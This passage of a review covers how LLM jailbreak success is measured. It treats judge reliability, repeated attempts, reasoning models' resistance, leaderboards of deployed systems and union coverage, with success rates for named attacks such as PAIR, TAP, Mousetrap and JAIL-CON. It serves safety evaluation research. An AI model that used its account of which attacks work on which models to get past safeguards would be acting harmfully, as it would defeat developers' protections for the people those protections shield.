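Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The full replies turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring rule gives such replies little or no credit:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

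Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a chatbot's explanation of the sawing trick gets a 4 for being specific and a 5 for being convincing, the rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 1, so the score is 0.875. A reply that doesn't refuse but only repeats the question gets a 1 on both and scores 0, the same as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

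Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the PAIR paper overestimated it by 0.15. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

Part of the overestimate occurs because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. To separate willingness from ability, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore tend to overrate these jailbreaks.

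A strict judge can also miss real successes. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the target model interprets the harmful request correctly and answers it completely. Their system removes the surrounding story or code and judges only the passages relevant to the request. It agreed with human labels on 97% of 330 replies without obvious refusals.

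StrongREJECT's rule, run with GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the labels 81% of the time. That is only slightly better than marking every reply a failure, which would have scored 78% because most replies were failures. The rule found only 26% of the real successes. Some of the contrast with Souly's results probably comes from the test set, since Souly and colleagues kept refusals, which are easy to judge. Huang and colleagues also labelled the replies by the definition their own system uses, which favours that system. Still, the 2.7% for translation attacks may be somewhat low, even if most of those replies were useless.

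### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time, and 400 attempts about 98%.

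Repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate even without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues tried each of the 50 plain requests once on Llama-2, none succeeded under any of the three judges. They then collected 100 replies to each request at the software's default settings, and the success rate rose to 100% by keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT rules. In an informal manual check, it was about 42%. Many of the apparent successes were incoherent text, but the model did eventually help with a large share of the requests it had first refused.

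Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran a similar test on Llama-2 7B with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sampled 50 replies to each plain request, with more random output, and reached a success rate of 83%. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But a new attack that needs 50 attempts should at least have a higher success rate than asking the plain question 50 times.

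Changing the attempt limit can also reverse which attack ranks higher. In Nguyen's first set-up, DeepInception had one attempt per request on Vicuna and succeeded 32% of the time, while repeated rewording had up to 25 attempts and succeeded 64% of the time. When both had at most five attempts, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. This change also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

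### Why attempts are not independent

The formula applies to one request with a fixed $p$, but some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose 1% of requests succeed on every attempt and the rest never do. The average $p$ is still 0.01, and the formula gives a 60% success rate after 90 attempts, but the actual rate is only 1%. Using the average overstates the benefit of extra attempts whenever requests differ in difficulty.

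To deal with this, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's success probability as unknown and draws it from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected success rate after $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha, \beta + N)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

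where $B$ is the Beta function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average success probability is again 1%, but most requests are much harder than that and a few are much easier. After 90 attempts the expected rate is about 21%, compared with 60% for identical requests.

Real results can be even more uneven. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found one group of requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. A large share never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the researchers had to add a separate group with zero probability of success to their model.

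Attempts can also depend on one another. PAIR uses earlier replies to write its next prompt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. But a filter that detects the topic of a request may block all 90 versions for the same reason.

### More attempts also mean more false positives

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ failures is $1 - (1-f)^K$. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If all 50 replies to each request fail, it would still count 39.5% of the requests as broken.

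Even a good judge can inflate the success rate when an attack is tried many times. The best of the six evaluators in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failures among Huang's 330 replies. At that rate, 50 failures would produce at least one false success 86% of the time. The real inflation should be smaller, because those replies include no obvious refusals and a judge's errors on similar replies are unlikely to be independent.

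*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open models. One attack, best-of-N, sends many randomly altered copies of a request, here up to 10,000. It had the highest measured success rate in one comparison, but fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people also considered harmful.

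Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of the same replies. The sample contained only replies that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the result probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for a request before counting it as broken.

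### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and the measurements must be accurate enough to support the comparison (measurement validity).

One comparison cited as incoherent tested GCG against a method that varies how the model generates its text. On Llama-2 13B, the reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for the new method. However, GCG got one reply per request, while the new method could choose the best of 392, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better with equal attempts.

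Validity can fail even when the attempts match. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. With one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Real judges' error rates also vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular safe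 behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error on other models.

The equation also shows why false positives matter most on robust models. Suppose the true success rate is 60% on an old model and 2% on a new one, and the judge labels 90% of successes and 5% of failures as successful on both. The measured rates are then 56% and 6.7%. The true rate has fallen 30-fold but the measured rate only about eightfold, because nearly three quarters of the apparent successes on the new model are errors. False positives can therefore hide part of a real decline even when the same judge scores both models.

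### Old attacks under a stricter judge

Huang and colleagues retested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using a smaller version of their judge. Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single family. This suggests that stricter judges in later papers don't fully explain the decline, because the same judge scored every model.

Several methods also did much worse than their original papers had reported. Huang and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic drift, in which an attack rewords a request so much that its meaning changes. For example, an attacker might turn a question about how a magician saws an assistant in half into one about the history of stage magic. The old judge counts the chatbot's answer as a success even though it doesn't explain the trick.

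The test probably exaggerates some of these drops, because the researchers seem to have used the same prompts on all 12 models. They made these prompts for 60 harmful questions, using Llama-2 7B or GPT-4o-mini. For a method like PAIR, this measures how well existing prompts transfer, whereas in the original paper PAIR could adapt its prompts to each target. The decline on newer models might also have been smaller if the researchers had rerun each method.

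Small models sometimes had lower success rates than large ones because they often couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies, not because they were safer. A more capable successor might understand the same prompt and answer it, so the success rate could rise even if its safety training were no worse.

### Single prompts and conversations

The form of the test matters for proprietary models too. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's study from Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the conversations contained 6,986 attacks in total. These are some of the results:

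| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost immune to single prompts, but a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it worked, which is roughly what we'd expect if attackers benefit from extra turns and feedback. Extra turns can't explain why the Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. They may have been unusually weak against Cisco's particular set of single prompts, which Cisco chose partly for their high success rates.

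The two columns also count different things. Each single prompt was one attempt, but each conversation contained about five attacks on average, so the multi-turn figure is not the share of conversations that succeeded. Conley and Chang did not recheck the success or failure labels on the attacks, and they tested the models without the filters of a finished product. Their results show that single-turn tests can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's resistance, but not how much of the gap comes from the conversation itself.

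### What a fair comparison across models needs

The recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, together with the problems above, suggest these conditions:

- Every model gets the same requests, and answering them clearly breaks the rules. One supposedly harmful set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined asked for tips on using adult dating apps.
- The researcher either reuses the same prompts on every model or reruns the method on every model, and keeps the filters and generation settings comparable.
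- Every model gets the same number of attempts. The researcher reports the success rate at several limits, next to the rate for repeating the plain request just as often.
- The judge scores whether the reply answers the original request, and is not the model that guided the attack. People check its errors separately for each model and attack, including on the replies that the attack selected as its best.
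- The results separate refusals from failed attempts to answer, so that a weak model doesn't pass for a safe one.

Different papers rarely measure success rates with the same judge and attempt limit. If an attack scored 90% in its original paper and 20% in a later one, a stricter judge or a lower attempt limit may explain most of the drop. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, found that the reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

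The decline in success rate for prompts reused on newer models holds up best under stricter judging. Huang's results show this decline across two model families. Souly and colleagues, using their own scoring rule, also found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B.

The evidence for a general decline in rerun methods is weaker. In Souly's tests, the most effective jailbreaks included PAIR and PAP, and the best single method averaged 0.72 to 0.74 on all three models. At least between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the strongest attack's score did not drop under a strict judge.

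## Whether reasoning models really resist jailbreaks better

Published attacks succeed much less often against OpenAI's newer models, which reason before they answer, than against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which don't. But OpenAI also changed its safety training and filters over the same years, so the lower rates alone don't show that reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

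Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has released. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, so some attacks had more attempts than others, but the set of attacks was the same for every model.

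Average success rates are a poor guide to how well any one attack works. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including TAP, which had succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o in a separate test. But two versions of JAIL-CON, an attack that obscures the wording of a request, succeeded on GPT-5.1 94% and 90% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B resisted half of the attacks completely, but Mousetrap succeeded against it 82% of the time and RTS 51%. Without those two, its average would fall from 9% to 5%. By contrast, every attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time.

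The two newer OpenAI models also had different weak points, so a method that breaks one reasoning model may fail on another, even from the same company. The version of JAIL-CON that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that package a request as code, a database query or some other formal structure had an average success rate of 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a commercial assistant has to handle such formats reliably, which gives attackers more opportunities, while OpenAI could tune GPT-OSS-120B more cautiously.

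A few strong attacks can make a whole type of attack look better suited to reasoning models. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many independent prompts averaged 50.9%, while attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 26.8%. But two of the five sampling attacks were versions of JAIL-CON, and the other three averaged about 23%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback.

The low averages on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are consistent with reasoning protecting a model, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Both models have the same developer, and Fang and colleagues do not report how much reasoning they allowed either one. Qwen3 14B, which can also reason before it answers, averaged 71.4%, close to GPT-4o. The result for GPT-OSS-120B does suggest that a model can resist most published attacks without a company's filters, since anyone can run an open model without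 them.

### Reasoning models at both ends of the scale

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 models from a wider range of developers. Their jailbreak score averages three of these tests: known prompt tricks, requests in ciphers, and PAIR. They left the providers' content filters on and tried each prompt once.

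The study's labels "Claude-4.5" and "GPT-5" are misleading because they refer to the smaller models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. The table below uses the full names. Higher scores are better in both columns, and the last column shows how well each model avoided refusing harmless requests.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless requests handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|
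| Qwen3.5 27B | optional | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | optional | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 51.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | yes | 47.4 | 94.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length but resisted jailbreaks no better than GPT-4o. Grok 3 Mini did slightly worse than both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which doesn't reason, did much better than all three. Reasoning therefore isn't enough to protect a model, since DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini fell well short of GPT-5 mini.

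The last column suggests that developers differ in how cautious they make their models. Across all the models, higher jailbreak resistance went with more refusals of harmless requests, though only moderately (a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores). A company can make its model more cautious about anything that looks suspicious, but this annoys users. DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, seem to have made these models less cautious. Caution doesn't explain everything, though, because GPT-5 mini resisted far more jailbreaks than Claude 3.5 Haiku and also refused fewer harmless requests.

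Deniz and colleagues capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, which may have inflated some of the scores. If the cap includes the reasoning, a model that thinks for a long time can run out of tokens before it answers, and a judge may count the missing answer as resistance. This might explain why Qwen3.5 27B resisted almost every jailbreak but scored only 85.6 on general safety tests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.0. Most of those tests use undisguised requests, which a model would normally be expected to handle better than jailbreaks. However, the two sets of tests use different judges, so the cap may not be the cause, and DeepSeek-R1 did not score high under the same cap.

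There is also some evidence that teaching a model to reason can make it more fragile. Deniz and colleagues tested a small model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and found that its score for robustness to altered wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6. They attribute the drop to the training method, in which the small model learns only from the larger model's text and is never corrected on its own output. Another imitation method did much less damage to the same base model. The models were tested on classifying short texts with small adversarial changes, not on refusing requests, but a model that misreads a slightly altered sentence is unlikely to be good at recognising a disguised request.

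Deniz and colleagues also found unevenness, as Fang did. The gap between a model's best and worst categories of attack within a jailbreak test averaged 47 points, the largest average among the nine areas they studied.

### Three Claude models

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in safety policy. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which also develops the attack software used in the study. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, from five different companies, called the reply harmful. These are the success rates over 7,826 harmful requests, except that PAIR covered only part of the set:

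| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewording) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Six static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, almost never worked. Their success rates count each disguise as a separate attempt, so they are a little lower than per-request rates would be. But even if each of the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the six disguises together would have worked on only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

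Franco concludes that adaptive attacks now dominate, but the figures support a slightly different reading. TAP had up to three rounds to improve its prompts, yet about half of its successes on the two Fable models came in the first round, before it had much feedback from the target. On Fable 5.1, PAP, which uses no feedback, did nearly as well as TAP. The successful attacks all use an attacker model to write a plausible reason for each request. The static disguises apply the same transformation to every request, and developers have had years to train against those transformations.

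Fable 5's advantage under TAP also depends on whether empty replies are counted. Opus 4.8 returned a reply to 91% of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to only 56%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that returns more of them can have a lower attack success rate even if the replies it does give are harmful just as often. Among the prompts that drew a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1.

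Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP to how often Fable 5 declined to reply. That description seems right, but the protection is still real, because a user who gets no reply gets no harmful help. The prompts that each model answered may also differ in difficulty, which would make the adjusted rates hard to compare. An empty reply may also come from a filter in Anthropic's interface instead of the model, in which case part of Fable 5's lead doesn't come from its reasoning.

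Under PAP the differences remained after this adjustment, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Anthropic offers adjustable reasoning on all of these models, so the ability to reason can't explain why PAP works so much better on one than another. Fable 5.1 is also newer than Fable 5, which goes against the idea that each release is harder to jailbreak. However, Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and it may have been more persuasive. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did face the same attacker, and PAP still succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8.

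The models were also weak on different topics. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 22% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model, while requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 46% of the time on Fable 5.1. Training and filters aimed at particular topics would explain this pattern better than a general ability to recognize disguised requests, which should help with both topics.

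### The same model with reasoning on and off

The models in every comparison so far differed in training as well as reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a better test. The Cisco study by Conley and Chang did this with Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI offers with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of single-prompt attacks from 34% to 24% and that of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%.

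These drops are too large to be chance. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so the margin of error is about 3 points for the 88% and 4 or 5 points for the 43%. Each conversation contained about five attacks, which are not really independent of each other. But even if we count only the 97 or so conversations per model, the margins are about 6 and 10 points, much smaller than the 45-point drop.

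Comparing Grok with and without reasoning gives the clearest evidence that reasoning can make a model harder to jailbreak, though it covers only one model. Filters probably don't explain the drop in jailbreak success, because Conley and Chang left them out of the tests. But outsiders can't confirm that the two versions differ only in reasoning. xAI might also have given the reasoning version more safety training.

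Grok was still far from secure with reasoning on. Its 43% was the third-highest multi-turn rate among the 15 models and settings in the study, behind only Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 11%, which is 32 points lower. That gap is large, though smaller than the effect of turning on Grok's reasoning.

Earlier tests gave mixed results on whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. It helped the o1 models resist reused jailbreaks, but not an attacker that kept rewording its requests. It made little difference to how often the open models Wu tested refused plainly harmful requests, or to how well the Qwen model Hofer tested resisted prompt injection.

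One way to reconcile these results is that reasoning helps most when a prompt disguises a request the model would otherwise refuse, because the model can work out what the prompt is asking for. This would explain why Grok benefited so much in conversations, where attackers often build up to a request gradually. Reasoning would add little when the request is already plain, as in Wu's test, or when an attacker has rewritten it into something the developer's rules may allow. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

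### Reasoning as a weakness

Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning. Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced Mousetrap as a way of fooling large reasoning models. It hides a harmful request behind steps that the model has to work through, so a model that follows them carefully recovers the request and may then answer it.

GPT-OSS-120B fits this account well. Although it resisted nearly every other attack in the tests by Fang and colleagues, Mousetrap succeeded against it 82% of the time. But Mousetrap also succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has no separate reasoning stage, and 87.5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different set of requests. The attack may only need a model that can follow multi-step instructions. This shows that reasoning doesn't always protect a model, but reasoning may not have caused the failure.

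Yong and Bach's models are more direct evidence that reasoning can make a model less safe, because they came up with excuses for helping with harmful requests in their own reasoning, without an attacker. In Hagendorff's tests, the reasoning model o4-mini did no better than Llama 3.1 70B, which does not reason. A developer that adds reasoning to a weakly protected model may therefore gain less than the Grok result suggests.

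### Which deployed systems held in July 2026

For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the four systems through their companies' standard APIs, with whatever filters the companies had in place. Every system ran at a medium or high reasoning setting. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

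They built 1,500 attacks, mostly from public techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester specified the other 500. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, and they estimated the cost of finding one by random search.

| System | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
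|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that were jailbroken, ran at their highest reasoning setting. The other two started at medium, and the researchers would have retested any promising attack at high. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and they chose the settings with that in mind. If they are right, differences in reasoning effort can't explain the result, because the higher settings should have made Grok and Gemini harder to jailbreak.

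A failure to recognise harmful requests doesn't explain it well either. When asked directly, every model rated nearly all of the chemical and explosives requests as harmful, and refused them when no jailbreak was used. Grok's and Gemini's safeguards failed once the same requests came inside an attack, which may have made the harm harder to detect or given the model a reason to ignore it.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have limits. If 0.3% of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

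$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 working attacks. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely, but they are not a random sample. The estimate of over $14,000 is a similar statistical lower bound, so the real cost could be much higher.

The automatic judges were also strict. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of the requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The clearest successes are probably easier to detect than the overall miss rate suggests. Still, some attacks that were reliable in practice may be missing from the table. Including them would be more likely to change a zero into a small number than to change the ranking.

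The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak is also a different measure from an ordinary success rate. Franco found that TAP worked on 5% of requests to Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can be true, because an attack that fails on most requests is not universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search for a prompt by querying the target repeatedly. They note that these attacks can be especially effective on the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress.

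Human experts who could spend hours adapting to a single system have done better. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported in December 2025 that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Those systems were older than the ones on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the result is still a reason to read "held" as "held against the attacks tried".

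### Where reasoning ends and safety work begins

Davies also compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on capability benchmarks. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so a linear fit explains only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Panfilov's formula gives capability a much larger role, but it describes automated attackers and leaves out three models with unusually heavy safety training. Davies's figure compares systems from companies that put very different amounts of effort into safeguards. He credits that effort for improvements in resistance, such as the increase in the time needed to jailbreak some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

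The time needed to find a jailbreak also depended on the topic. According to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Reasoning ability probably doesn't explain this gap, because a model doesn't reason better about biology than about other subjects. A more likely explanation is that companies apply some of their strongest filters and training to biological weapons, which they regard as one of the gravest risks.

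The same pattern appears between versions of Grok. Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Both versions ran at high reasoning. If better reasoning had caused the improvement in biology, it should also have helped with explosives or cyberattacks. Targeted work on biological safeguards is a more natural explanation, although xAI would have to confirm it.

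A security vendor's rankings suggest that a company's position can also change quickly. F5 Labs (2026) reported in July that flagship models had become similar in capability, but their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since listed Grok 4.7 High in third place with a score of 93. "High" presumably refers to the reasoning setting, but Grok 4.5 also ran at high when FAR.AI broke it for $58, so a higher setting is unlikely to be the whole reason for the rise. F5's tests differ from FAR.AI's, so a high score on them doesn't mean that Grok 4.7 would resist FAR.AI's attacks.

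The evidence therefore suggests that reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks, but only to a limited extent. Within a single model, it can make many disguised requests easier to refuse, and it halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. It does not explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored like GPT-4o, why a persuasive rewording worked much better on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, or why two systems were jailbroken in July 2026 at their highest reasoning settings. These results fit better with differences in what each developer trained its model to refuse and which filters it added.

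The effects of reasoning and safety work are hard to separate completely, because some safety work, such as deliberative alignment, teaches a model what to reason about. Timm and colleagues also recommend that companies monitor a model's reasoning and stop it when it turns towards harmful help, which is only possible if the model reasons. To measure how much of the protection depends on reasoning, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same safety data, teach only one to reason about the rules, and test both with reasoning on and off, without any filters. The four results would show whether reasoning protects a model by itself or mainly makes good safety training more effective.

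## Why different attacks may add up

The 30 attacks Fang and colleagues ran gave very uneven results, and one that nearly always broke GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. An attacker who doesn't know a model's weak point could therefore try several attacks on every request. This helps only if the attacks succeed on different requests, which is impossible to tell from their success rates alone. Two attacks that each succeed on 50 of 100 requests may succeed on the same 50, or together they may succeed on all 100.

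### Union coverage

Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one attack in a set breaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, define it for a set of attack settings $\mathcal{V}$ and a set of requests $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

Here $S(v)$ is the set of requests that setting $v$ breaks. The same formula works for entirely different attacks.

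Suppose a tester has 100 requests and tries three attacks on each, using a story, a cipher and a persuasive rewording. Each attack breaks 20 requests. If they all break the same 20, the union coverage is 20%, and the second and third attacks add nothing. If they never overlap, it is 60%. If they are independent, meaning that one attack's success on a request doesn't change the others' chances, all three fail on a request with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the union coverage is 48.8%.

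The union also uses three attempts per request, while each attack alone uses one. By the formula for repeated attempts, a single attack with a 20% chance on every request would also reach 48.8% in three tries. So a union that beats its best single attack doesn't by itself show that variety helped.

### The best setting and all the settings

Maple and colleagues studied how much a paper leaves out when it reports only an attack's best setting. They tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The first, PAIR, comes with three instruction templates for its attacker model, based on role-play, logical argument and authority. They ran each template for one, two and three rounds of rewriting, for nine settings in total. The second, bijection learning, uses examples in the prompt to teach the target a made-up letter code, then sends the request in that code. They ran it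 in 36 settings.

To describe how typical the best result is, they define a variant sensitivity measure:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The measure is 0 when every setting works equally well and close to 1 when only one works. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average across its settings was 39.7%, so the measure is (69 − 39.7)/69, or about 0.42.

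| Attack and target | Best setting | Average setting | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.42 |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

Union coverage exceeded the best single setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. On Llama-3.1 8B, the 17% success rate leaves out more than half of the requests that some version of the attack can break.

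The sensitivity measure is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the tester includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings never worked. Leaving them out would lower the measure from 0.86 to 0.59 without changing the best result or the union. PAIR's averages likewise include versions that stop after one or two rounds. If only the three-round versions are counted, the measure falls to 0.14 on Mistral-7B and 0.11 on Qwen3-0.6B, so the three templates differ much less than the published values suggest.

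The bijection settings are also less varied than they look. They differ in how many letters the code changes, and the most successful ones on all three models change none, so the target read the request in ordinary spelling after some practice examples. Six of these plain settings covered 95% of requests on Mistral-7B and 83% on Qwen3-0.6B, so most of the union on those two models came from asking a weakly protected model a nearly plain question six times. The Llama-3.1 8B results are better evidence that variety helps, because the six plain settings covered 31% of requests and adding the settings with a real code raised this to 43%.

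A judge's mistakes also accumulate over 36 attempts, but they probably explain little of the attacks' combined success. On Qwen3-0.6B, the judge accepted none of the 2,400 replies from the 24 settings that never worked.

### Giving both sides the same number of attempts

Over three rounds, PAIR uses up to nine prompts per request with all three templates, but only three with the best template alone. Maple and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison between the best template run for three rounds and all three templates run for one round each, since both use three prompts.

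| Up to three prompts per request | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Three templates, one round each | 48% | 66% |
| Best template, three rounds | 69% | 75% |
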